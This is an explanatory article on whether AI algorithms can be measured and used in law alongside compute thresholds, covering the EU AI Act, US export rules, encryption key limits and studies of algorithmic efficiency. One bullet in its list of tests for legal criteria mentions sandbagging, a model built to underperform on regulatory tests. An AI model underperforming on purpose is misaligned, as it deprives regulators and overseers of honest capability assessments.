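# Algorithmic sophistication as a regulatory criterion: can advances in AI algorithms be measured and governed?

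## Why would a regulator want to measure algorithms?

Algorithmic sophistication means how advanced an AI system's model design, training procedure and post-training techniques are. Neither engineers nor lawyers have agreed on a more exact definition. It matters to regulators because the main laws on advanced AI cover models based on the computing power used to train them, and better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computing power. A fixed threshold therefore corresponds to a different level of capability from one year to the next. Lawmakers might correct for this by measuring algorithms as well, but they would first need to know what to measure.

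### What goes into a model

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from over 30 countries and international bodies, traces progress in the most advanced AI to three inputs. Compute is the calculation that goes into a model and the hardware that performs it, for example tens of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks. Data is the material the model learns from, such as text from the internet. Algorithms are the methods that turn compute and data into a working model. The transformer, the network design behind most of today's leading models, was an algorithmic advance. Its "attention" mechanism gives more weight to the parts of an input that matter most, such as the words that determine a sentence's meaning.

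A training run combines the three. A model starts as a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, in a particular arrangement, called the architecture. The training program feeds examples through the model, measures the error in its output, adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, and repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. This first and largest stage is called pre-training. The next stage, post-training, includes fine-tuning, which continues training on a narrower set of data, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

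Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives a worked example. Nvidia's A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations per second, and a week has about 605,000 seconds, so one chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP would need about 53,000 chips for a week, and more in practice, since chips seldom reach their rated speed. The similar-looking unit FLOP/s measures how fast a chip works. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, likens the compute used in training to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s would then be the car's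 speed.

A count of training compute interests regulators because of scaling laws, which are mathematical relationships, fitted to past training runs, between training compute and a model's loss, the amount of error in its predictions. As developers add compute, along with parameters and data, loss falls fairly smoothly. Practical abilities improve too, but less evenly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and scores jumped well above chance at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing marking, which gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right. They may be correct, but all-or-nothing is often the standard that matters, as with a self-driving car that either crashes or does not.

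Scaling laws are observations about past training runs and are not guaranteed to hold for future ones. They also hold only for a given architecture and training algorithm. A better algorithm achieves a lower loss with the same compute.

### Why the laws count compute

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law or policy applies to a model or its developer. Heim and Koessler think it should serve as a first filter, an easy test that finds the few models worth a closer look. Evaluations and risk assessments should then determine what the developer has to do. Other fields of law use similar filters. The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, although reaching that number does not in itself make a platform dangerous.

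Compute suits this job for several practical reasons. A developer can calculate it from the model's specifications or from records of hardware use. Developers can also estimate it before training starts, and they have their own reason to do so, since a run on tens of thousands of chips needs a budget. A regulator can therefore require precautions, such as protecting the weights against theft, while the run is still under way. Outsiders can check the figure too, because a cloud company that rents out chips knows how much computing a customer used without needing to see the customer's architecture or data.

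A high compute threshold also spares universities and small firms, because training runs above it cost so much. Heim and Koessler estimate that computing costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and about $70 million for one of 10^26. Their estimates assume that an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $1.80 an hour, which they call rather optimistic, and exclude staff and the experiments that precede the final run. Bengio and colleagues put the computational resources for a current frontier run at roughly $500 million. The sponsor of California's law made the same point in an analysis for the California Legislature, describing the companies above the state's threshold as ones that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

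The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 51*, text consolidated to July 2026). In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data; President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, also uses 10^26. In mid-2024, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26. The largest training runs have now probably crossed that threshold, according to Bengio and colleagues.

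### Equal compute, unequal models

Suppose that two developers each train a model with 10^25 FLOP, four years apart. A compute threshold treats the two models alike, but the second may be far more capable because its developer can draw on four more years of research. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of two to six each year. If the rate were constant, the later run would match a run from four years earlier that used between 16 and nearly 1,300 times as much compute. A range this wide makes it difficult to write a correction for algorithmic progress into law.

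OpenAI likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 scores higher on a range of tests, including GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. A regulator who used training compute to judge how capable the two models were would probably have ranked the less capable model higher.

Post-training can make one version of a model much more capable than another with little difference in training compute. Heim and Koessler report that the techniques available in 2024 could improve a model by as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, while fine-tuning usually used only about 1% as much compute as pre-training. They would exclude post-training from the compute count, partly because it adds so little and partly because downstream developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly. The EU and California both include it. Either way, the count misses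 most of the improvement, since including post-training adds only about 1% to the total even when the gain is equivalent to a fivefold increase. This problem has probably grown, because Bengio and colleagues find that recent improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from inference compute, the computing power spent when someone uses the finished model. A training count does not include inference compute in ordinary use.

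Heim and Koessler argue that better algorithms arrive gradually and across the whole field, so a developer cannot simply decide to use less compute and keep the same capability, and regulators can revise the threshold as methods improve. This is a fair defence against the charge that compute thresholds are easy to evade, but regulators still need to know how far methods have improved. The EU AI Act already lists "algorithmic improvements" among the reasons for amending its threshold, but gives no method for measuring them. Annex XIII of the Act, which lists what the Commission should consider when it designates a model case by case, includes parameters, training data, compute, capabilities and numbers of users, but does not name algorithms, the third input alongside data and compute.

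With a reliable measure of algorithms, a regulator could move the threshold at the right speed or replace it with a criterion based on both methods and operations, though either change would have to be workable as law.

### What a legal criterion has to do

Six tests apply to any criterion that decides which models a law covers, whether it concerns compute, algorithms or something else.

- It tracks risk. Compute does this at some distance: it correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, and none of the three correlations is perfect. Small models can be dangerous too. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recalls the case of MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that, once its users set it to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours.
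- Lawyers can define it, so that a developer and a court reading the same text reach the same answer. Compute is better here than most candidates, but there is still no standard method for measuring it, and the disagreement over post-training is a disagreement about definition.
- Someone can measure it at reasonable cost and get the same result twice. The quality of training data matters a great deal to capability and fails this test, because nobody has an objective scale for it.
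- The developer knows the answer before training begins. Scores on capability tests come too late if the aim is to protect a model during its training.
- An outsider can verify it, preferably without access to trade secrets.
- It is hard to game. A developer should not be able to lower the number while keeping the capability. Parameter counts are weak on this point, since developers can prune parameters from a finished model without necessarily making it less capable. Test scores are weak too: a company can design a model to underperform on the tests that matter for regulation, a practice known as sandbagging.

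Heim and Koessler compare eleven possible metrics in much this way. They do not separately test whether a metric is well defined, a test that a term like "sophistication" plainly needs and an operation count hardly does. They also consider how closely a metric follows the cost of development and how often regulators would have to update it. Cost matters for sparing small firms, but a law can deal with that separately. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the heavier duties apply only to developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

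"Model architecture and training algorithm" is the closest of the eleven metrics to algorithmic sophistication, but it compares poorly with training compute.

| Test | Training compute | Model architecture and training algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with risk | Medium | Low |
| Ease of measurement | High | Low |
| Difficulty of circumvention | High | Low to medium |
| Measurable before development | Yes | Yes |
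| Externally verifiable | High | Medium |

These ratings are Heim and Koessler's judgements, which they call a first pass in need of empirical work, and some entries in the right-hand column are better supported than others. The low rating for risk rests on research in which compute explained much more of a model's capability than its architecture did. That may well be right for the history of the field, but it is less helpful for comparing two models trained at different times with equal compute. Compute cannot explain a difference in capability between them, and better methods are an obvious candidate. The low rating for ease of measurement is harder to dispute. An architecture has many dimensions, improvements often come in steps, and the parts interact. For example, a certain number of layers may work well with one learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) and badly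 with another. There is no obvious way to combine all this into a single figure.

Some of these tests already have legal force. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update SB 53's definition of a frontier model. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how complex that determination is, and whether parties other than the developer can verify it. Anyone proposing to add algorithms to the California definition would have to address all three questions.

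## Can algorithmic sophistication be defined in law?

A statute could define algorithmic sophistication by listing advanced techniques, by setting a limit on a measurable property of an algorithm, or by referring to what the algorithm achieves. EU legislators and US officials have tried listing techniques, and export controls on encryption have used a measurable property for decades. The drafters mostly wanted to settle what counts as AI or strong encryption and did not need to rank algorithms by how advanced they are, but they still ran into many of the problems that a ranking would bring.

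### The EU's list of techniques

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, defined AI partly by technique. A Council working paper, *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), reproduces the wording. Software was an AI system if its developer had used at least one technique from Annex I and if it could generate outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. Annex I had three entries:

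- machine learning, with deep learning, reinforcement learning and both supervised and unsupervised learning as examples;
- approaches based on logic or stored knowledge, such as symbolic reasoning and expert systems, which are programs that apply rules written down by specialists;
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (updating probabilities as evidence arrives), and search and optimisation methods.

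The third entry covers much ordinary software. A route planner searches for the shortest path and recommends it, so it arguably meets both conditions. The list also does not separate advanced methods from simple ones, since a student's spam filter and the largest language model both fall under machine learning.

The Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, dismantled the list in stages. In November 2021 its Slovenian presidency proposed that a system must also be able to work out how to reach its objectives "by learning, reasoning or modelling". The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) explains that this would exclude traditional software that people do not normally regard as AI. The presidency kept the list in Annex I, which the Commission could amend by delegated act (a rule it adopts itself under powers granted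 by the main law), and wanted the Commission to check every 24 months whether it needed changing.

A year later, the Czech presidency removed the Commission's power to update the definition by delegated act, according to Agence Europe's *Czech Presidency of EU Council wants to review European Commission's powers*. The Commission would have kept a narrower power to specify and update techniques within the remaining categories. That December, the Council of the EU (2022) adopted a common position that limited the definition to machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, dropping the entry on statistics and search.

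Parliament wanted a definition that other countries could share. In the debate of 13 June 2023 (European Parliament, 2023), one of the two members steering the bill said that its definition matched those of the OECD and of partners such as the United States. The final Article 3(1) covers a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Techniques now appear only in recital 12, part of the explanatory preamble, which gives machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as examples of ways to infer.

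The EU thus dropped the list partly because of its breadth and partly because of who would control it. A list of techniques goes out of date if only the legislature can change it, but letting the executive change it lets the executive decide whom the law covers. The EU could avoid this problem by describing what AI does in general terms, because it only had to distinguish AI from other software. A law on sophistication would have to distinguish this year's methods from those of three years ago, which requires much more detail and much more frequent revision.

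A broad list of techniques can cover a major advance without distinguishing it from earlier methods. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained by large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and DeepSeek published a method for a comparable model four months later. This use of reinforcement learning was among the most important algorithmic changes of the decade so far, but Annex I would not have needed amending to cover it, because reinforcement learning had been on the list from the start.

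### Emerging technologies in US export law

The US Commerce Department drew up a similar list in November 2018. Congress had told the government to identify "emerging" technologies essential to national security so that it could control their export, and the department published a notice asking for public comments on how to identify them. One of the notice's 14 categories was AI and machine learning, with eleven examples: neural networks and deep learning, evolutionary and genetic computation, reinforcement learning, computer vision, expert systems, speech and audio processing, natural language processing, planning, audio and video manipulation, AI cloud technologies, and AI chipsets.

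The notice imposed no controls, and its examples would make poor law. They mix methods (neural networks), tasks (computer vision) and hardware (chipsets), so a single product can fall under three headings. They also include expert systems, which date from the 1970s and were hardly an emerging technology in 2018. The statute that gave the department this job also defines AI for military purposes, but that definition is no tidier. Stanford HAI's *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) describes its five alternatives, which range from a system that performs tasks in unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight to "a set of techniques, including machine learning".

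When the Commerce Department did control a piece of AI software, in January 2020, it went to the other extreme, with a very narrow definition. The rule covered software specially designed for training a deep convolutional neural network to analyse satellite and aerial imagery automatically, and only if the software also had four listed features, one of them a graphical interface for picking out objects such as vehicles or houses. An exporter can apply that definition, but it ties the rule to convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. In October 2020 researchers at Google published the vision transformer, which classifies images without convolutional layers. On a literal reading, software that trains a vision transformer for the same job falls outside the rule.

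A law that tried to name advanced language-model designs would probably age as quickly. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn list several recent alternatives to the standard transformer in *Beyond FLOPs*. State space models summarise the text so far in a compact "state" instead of comparing every word with every other. Google DeepMind's Griffin combines a similar summary with attention to nearby words only, and performed about as well as comparable transformers after training on less than a sixth as much text. Engineers can reasonably disagree about whether Griffin is a transformer, but if a statute used the word, a developer's legal liability would depend on the answer.

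Naming a technique works better when the law ties it to something measurable. The RAISE Act, which New York's governor signed in December 2025, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. As Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe it, the act also covered models made from those by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation brings a model under the law only if the stronger model crossed the threshold itself. It is still unclear how much training on a stronger model's outputs counts as distillation. Much of the text on the internet now comes from language models, so a developer who trains on web pages will take in some of it without intending to distil anything.

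### Is regression AI?

The European Commission had to address techniques again after the AI Act became law, because companies asked which of their systems "infer". It approved a draft of its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* in February 2025 and issued the final text on 29 July. The Commission describes the guidelines as non-binding and expects to update them.

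They place four groups of simple systems outside the definition:

- systems that improve or speed up mathematical optimisation;
- basic data processing, such as sorting a database or displaying sales figures;
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores the positions by fixed rules;
- simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature as the average of last week's.

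The general reasoning is that some of these systems infer, but only narrowly, because they have a limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output. But simple systems can still be powerful. IBM's Deep Blue relied largely on search and hand-tuned scoring when it beat the world chess champion in 1997.

Regression is the hardest case. Linear regression fits a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, to past data in order to predict a quantity. Logistic regression predicts a probability. A bank might use it to estimate the chance that a borrower will default:

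probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁ × income + b₂ × debt

The bank uses a program to find the values of b₀, b₁ and b₂ that best fit the records of past loans, rather than choosing them by hand. This counts as learning from data on any ordinary understanding of the term.

The guidelines nevertheless exclude systems that accelerate or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods", as quoted by the law firm Stevens & Bolton. It is unclear whether this excludes regression itself or only systems that accelerate or approximate it. The phrase is also technically odd, because regression is a statistical model, not the optimisation method used to fit it. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) says only that regression "could" fall out of scope.

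The Commission argues that such models should be excluded because, although they can infer, they do not go beyond "basic data processing". According to the summary in the newsletter *AI Act AI system definition and insurance*, one indication of this is that people have used the system in an established way for many years. Age is easy to check, but it does not separate regression from neural networks very well, since banks were already using neural networks to read cheques in the 1990s.

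There is no clear mathematical boundary between them either. The formula above also describes a single artificial neuron, with a weight for each input and a curve that turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. Feeding the outputs of several such neurons into another makes a small neural network, which a developer can train by the same procedure of measuring the error and adjusting the weights. Basic data processing becomes AI somewhere between one neuron and a language model with billions of weights, but the guidelines do not give a threshold. The Act treats the assessment of a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. If regression is outside the definition, a bank that scores its customers with the formula above does not have to meet the high-risk duties, while a competitor that scores the same customers with a small neural network does, even if its decisions are no better or worse.

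Critics have found other inconsistencies. Recital 12 excludes systems that run solely on rules defined by people, yet the guidelines include logic- and knowledge-based systems. Reed Smith's *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system* describes these as relying on predefined rules and facts instead of learning from data. Data Protection Report finds no obvious logic behind which examples the guidelines include and exclude. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties also criticizes the guidelines in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025).

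The guidelines accept that simple prediction systems may technically use machine learning, but exclude them because a basic statistical rule could match their performance. The Commission had set out to classify methods, yet this exclusion depends on a comparison of results.

### Why key length worked for encryption

Export law has regulated one kind of algorithm, encryption, with a numerical threshold. US rules control symmetric ciphers, in which the sender and receiver share one secret key, if the key is longer than 56 bits (ones and zeros), subject to various exemptions. These rules follow the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among some 40 countries.

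If an attacker has no better method than trying every key, the length of the key determines how much work the attack takes. A 56-bit key has 2^56 possible values, or about 72 quadrillion. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine that found such a key in less than three days. Each additional bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key has 2^72 (about 5 × 10^21) times as many possible values, a difference too large to overcome by adding hardware.

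Key length therefore does well on most of the tests for a legal criterion. It is a whole number, the designer knows it before writing any code, and anyone with the specification can check it. There is also a mathematical reason why it should track what governments cared about, namely whether their intelligence agencies could read the message. (The same controls led to lawsuits over whether source code is protected speech, which is a separate difficulty.)

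The link holds only if the attacker has no shortcut. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has 26 × 25 × 24 × … × 1 possible keys, slightly more than an 88-bit key allows. Its key length is far above the 56-bit limit, but a patient reader can break it by hand by counting which letters occur most often.

The export rules deal with shortcuts by setting different limits for ciphers based on different mathematics. For RSA, the best-known public-key cipher (a type that uses one key to encrypt a message and another to decrypt it), the limit is 512 bits, because an attacker can factor a large number instead of trying keys one by one. For ciphers built on elliptic curves, the limit is 112 bits, because the best general attack takes about the square root of the number of possibilities, or 2^56 steps. For several newer families designed to withstand quantum computers, the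 rules set no length and instead name the mathematical problem on which the cipher relies. Even in encryption, then, a numerical limit works only within a family of algorithms that the law has first identified by technique.

A neural network has no equivalent of a cipher's key. Its countable properties, such as layers and parameters, describe its size, and developers can make a network larger without improving the method. There is also no agreed equivalent of "the work needed to break it". Cryptographers can calculate how hard an attacker must work to defeat a cipher, which has one job, but no theory predicts from a language model's design how well it will do at any of its thousands of uses.

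### Scoring GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3

A developer can describe an architecture completely, and regulators can require it to do so. Annex IV of the Commission's 2021 draft already asked providers of high-risk systems for the general logic of their algorithms and their key design choices. Turning that description into a score is difficult because, as Heim and Koessler object, there are many interacting dimensions. Two well-documented language models, OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 and DeepSeek-V3, released by a Chinese company in December 2024, illustrate the difficulty. The details below come from the developers' technical papers. A token is a word or part of a word.

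| Feature | GPT-2 (largest version) | DeepSeek-V3 | Main effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 48 | 61 | A somewhat deeper network |
| Parameters | 1.5 billion, all used for every token | 671 billion, of which 37 billion work on any one token | More capacity for each operation |
| Attention | Standard | "Latent" attention, which stores a compressed record of earlier text | Less memory when people use the model |
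| Training task | Predict the next token | Predict the next two tokens | More learned from each passage |
| Number format in training | 16 bits or more | 8 bits for most of the heavy arithmetic | Faster and cheaper operations |
| Longest input | 1,024 tokens | About 128,000 tokens | Can work with whole books |
| Post-training | None | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Follows instructions, reasons better |

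DeepSeek-V3 is plainly the more sophisticated of the two, but a regulator would need to know by how much, and the rows do not share a unit. The number of layers rose by about a quarter and the longest input more than a hundredfold, but that does not make the second change hundreds of times as important. Latent attention mainly helps once the model is in use. The 8-bit format makes each operation cheaper but does not reduce the number of operations, so the training-compute count is unchanged. Whether either should add to a model's score depends on whether the law is meant to address cost, capability or the compute count.

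Parameters look easier, since they can at least be counted. GPT-2 is a "dense" model, which uses every parameter to process every token. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts. Most of its layers contain 256 specialised sub-networks, and a routing program picks eight of them for each token, alongside one that is always active. DeepSeek-V3 has about 450 times as many parameters as GPT-2 if all of them are counted, and about 25 times as many if only those active for each token are counted. Heim and Koessler warn that a mixture of experts can change the parameter count greatly without necessarily making a model more capable. Google researchers trained large language models with this design in 2017, two years before GPT-2, so DeepSeek-V3 would gain little from its most conspicuous feature under a score that rewarded recent inventions.

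Adding up points row by row would also miss the interactions between rows. In a mixture-of-experts model, the router may send nearly all the input to a few experts, so the others learn little and the chips that host them sit idle. DeepSeek counters this during training by lowering the chance of selection for overused experts and raising it for underused ones. This method matters a good deal in DeepSeek-V3 but would do nothing in GPT-2, which has no experts. A regulator could not give it a fixed number of points, because its value depends on the rest of the design.

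Almost any scoring system would rank DeepSeek-V3 above GPT-2, but a legal threshold has to distinguish between models released at about the same time. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B five months before DeepSeek-V3 and chose a standard dense transformer with few changes, mainly to keep training stable. Training Llama took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, and matched or beat Llama on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. A checklist of advanced features would rank Llama well below DeepSeek-V3, while a compute threshold of 10^25 operations would cover only Llama. A law that relied on the checklist alone might exempt a highly capable model because its developer had chosen a conservative design and used more compute instead.

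A regulator could instead ask experts for an overall judgement, without adding up points. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, both practising lawyers, criticise compute thresholds but think that a qualitative test with several parts would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation. They describe a sophisticated model as one that people can apply flexibly across many contexts and to a wide range of tasks, which is a description of its performance, not its design. The weights for the rows in the table would also have to depend on performance, because a mixture of experts deserves more points than a few extra layers only if it does more for the finished model, for instance by letting it reach the same test score with less training compute.

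## How can algorithmic progress be turned into a number?

Researchers mostly do not try to score the design of an algorithm. They measure how much training compute it saves. If an old method needs 10^24 operations to reach a test score and a new one needs 2.5 × 10^23, the new method is four times as efficient, whatever its design. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, explains the two quantities behind this approach in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026):

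- compute-efficiency gain = compute the reference method needs for a given result ÷ compute the new method needs for the same result
- effective compute = compute-efficiency gain × training compute

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, using methods with a gain of 4 over a reference method. The effective compute is 8 × 10^25 FLOP, because the reference method would have needed that much compute to produce an equally capable model. This number means little unless the developer also names the reference method. Against a newer reference method that is twice as efficient as the first, the gain is only 2, and the same run has an effective compute of 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

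Neither formula depends on the reason for the saving, so cleaner training data counts as much as a better architecture. Distillation also counts, though the idea of effective compute only partly applies to it, as Ho acknowledges. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, for 3% of the training compute. Taken literally, that is about a 33-fold gain, but its developers could not have used distillation to match a BERT trained with 33 times as much compute, because no such model existed to learn from.

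Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed for a given capability. Studies usually report it as a halving time, the number of months in which the requirement falls by half. A halving time of h months corresponds to a yearly factor of 2^(12/h). If h is 8.4, the factor is 2^(12/8.4), or about 2.7, so each year developers need about 2.7 times less compute for the same result. Modest differences in the halving time become large ones after a few years:

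| Halving time | Fall in one year | Fall in four years |
|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 1.7 times | 8 times |
| 9 months | 2.5 times | 40 times |
| 8.4 months | 2.7 times | 52 times |
| 4.5 months | 6.3 times | about 1,600 times |

There are four main ways to estimate these figures, and a regulator would need different information and powers for each.

### The least compute for a fixed score

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, started from AlexNet, the image classifier whose success in 2012 set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. The test was ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the model's five best guesses, and AlexNet got 79.1% right. The two researchers, both at OpenAI, then worked as follows:

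1. They took later networks, mostly in open-source versions, and trained each one from scratch on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images.
2. They noted how many passes through the images each network needed to match AlexNet.
3. They multiplied the number of passes by the number of images and by the operations per image.
4. They arranged the results by date and kept the networks that had set a new low.

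AlexNet needed 90 passes at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-b0, published in 2019, needed four passes at 0.39 billion. The ratio, (90 × 0.77) ÷ (4 × 0.39), is about 44. A 44-fold fall over seven years means that the computation needed halved roughly every 16 months.

The result depends on choices that look minor. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and the other 28 added only 0.3 percentage points. If its developers had stopped at 62, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule on which the learning rate falls during training, and this change alone often raised a network's measured efficiency two- to fourfold. The measure can also rank a network below one that is less accurate: VGG-11, from 2014, ends up more accurate than AlexNet but needed about 1.4 times as much compute to reach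 AlexNet's score.

The measured gain also depends on the task. On English-to-French translation, the transformer needed 61 times less compute than a system from three years earlier. For the game of Go, Hernandez and Brown estimated an eightfold saving in about a year, though that saving came from a single research group.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, object that the answer also depends on the score. They estimated a halving time of 7.7 months for models that label 60% of ImageNet correctly with their first guess, but only 0.7 months for models that reach 88%. Hernandez and Brown had checked a second, higher target and found almost no difference, 17 months against 16. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because in Erdil and Besiroglu's figures the halving time hardly changes between 60% and 80% and falls sharply only near the best scores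 that any model had achieved. Early methods might need almost unlimited compute to reach those scores, which makes any later method look like an enormous advance. This is a problem for regulators, who care most about the scores that only the newest models can reach.

The method can produce absurd estimates when there are few models to compare. Ho points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year.

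A fixed score also measures only catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed for something a model can already do. The measurement starts from AlexNet's performance, so it leaves out the advance AlexNet itself made over earlier systems. Hernandez and Brown therefore think the 44-fold figure may greatly understate progress in image classification. They suggest, for example, that simply scaling up a 2013 game-playing program to match AlphaGo at Go could easily have taken 1,000 or more times the compute AlphaGo used.

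The same paper makes an early estimate of how much effective compute grew across the whole field. The compute used in the largest training runs grew about 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and image classifiers became 25 times as efficient. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5 million-fold increase in effective compute. Hernandez and Brown rightly call this estimate more speculative than the rest of their work, since it applies an efficiency gain measured on image classification to Go programs and language models.

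To use this method, a regulator would need to know how much compute each model had used when it first reached the chosen score, which is less than the total for the run. Papers seldom report this, and Hernandez and Brown had to get the figures for EfficientNet from its authors. A developer that tests its model at intervals during training already has them, so a regulator could probably collect them through a reporting duty with little extra work. Otherwise, the regulator would need the developer's code and would have to repeat the training. The regulator would also need a test that stays informative for years. Models took 15 years to reach human level on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and seven on ImageNet, but only nine months on GLUE, a set of language tasks.

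### A statistical model of scores, compute and dates

A researcher can also fit a single equation to models of all scores and dates instead of choosing one score. If a 2020 model performs as well as a 2016 model but used less compute, the equation attributes the difference to four years of better methods. With enough pairs like this, the researcher can estimate how much one year of better methods reduces the compute needed for the same performance.

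Erdil and Besiroglu did this for image classifiers. Their equation for effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale, was:

effective compute = constant + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × log(training compute)

A second equation of the same form covered the number of training images, and the two together predicted accuracy. Each year adds 0.159 to the total. A developer using the old methods would have to multiply training compute by about 2.8 to match that. Erdil and Besiroglu then refitted the equations to many resampled versions of their data, which gave an average halving time of about 9 months (95% interval about 4 to 25 months), equivalent to a factor of 2.5 a year. Between pairs of well-known models, they attributed 25% to 70% of the improvement in accuracy to algorithms and most of the rest to compute.

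Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the approach to text. They began with a scaling law that Google DeepMind researchers had published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's loss, N is its number of parameters, and D is the amount of text it was trained on. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its dataset became. The second term shrinks as the model grows, at a rate set by α, and the third shrinks as the dataset grows, at a rate set by β.

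Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" parameters and data, which grow by a constant percentage each year even if the real numbers stay the same. A model from a later year then has a lower predicted loss for the same N and D. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two growth rates add up, and the doubling time of effective compute (T_C) follows from those of effective parameters (T_N) and effective data (T_D):

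1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

If, say, effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months.

They collected more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, with scores on three standard text collections, the Penn Treebank and two drawn from Wikipedia. About 231 of the models had all the necessary information. The main analysis left out about 50 of these so that no paper supplied more than three models. They compared about 90 versions of the equation by how well each predicted the scores of models it had not been fitted to. The version they chose gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to 2.7 times per year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3.

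Even this range may be too narrow. In his 2026 newsletter, Ho lists the study's result, recalculated with updated data, as a factor of 3 per year, with an interval of 1.5 to 64. At the upper end, the compute needed would halve every two months. He also reports that another researcher found a bug in the study's code, which did not change the numbers very much. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds that existing estimates of the rate differ by an order of magnitude.

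Compounding increases the uncertainty. Ho and colleagues extrapolate a total gain of about 22,000 times from 2014 to 2023, while the preferred halving time of 8.4 months compounds to only about 7,400 times over nine years. They observed no gain as large as 10,000 times in their data, and they warn against concluding from the models that extremely small systems could match today's large ones. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period. They estimate that scaling compute accounts for 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance and algorithms for 5% to 40%.

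An equation like this can also estimate the gain from a single innovation. Ho and colleagues added a term that lowers the loss if the model is a transformer, and obtained a gain of 7.2 over earlier architectures, with an interval of 3.3 to 46. Hernandez and Brown estimated the transformer's gain at 61. They compared it with one older system on one translation task, while the 7.2 is an average over many older designs on general text, so both figures may be right. But lawmakers would have to choose between them if they wanted to assign the transformer a fixed gain.

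A regulator could use this method without training any models or seeing any code. It would need each model's training compute, a measure of its performance and its release date. Training compute is often the hardest to find. When a paper gave no figure, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated it from the model's specifications or from hardware use, often assuming that the chips ran at 30% of their rated speed. If the true share were 45%, the estimate would be a third too low. Requiring developers to report compute would remove this source of error.

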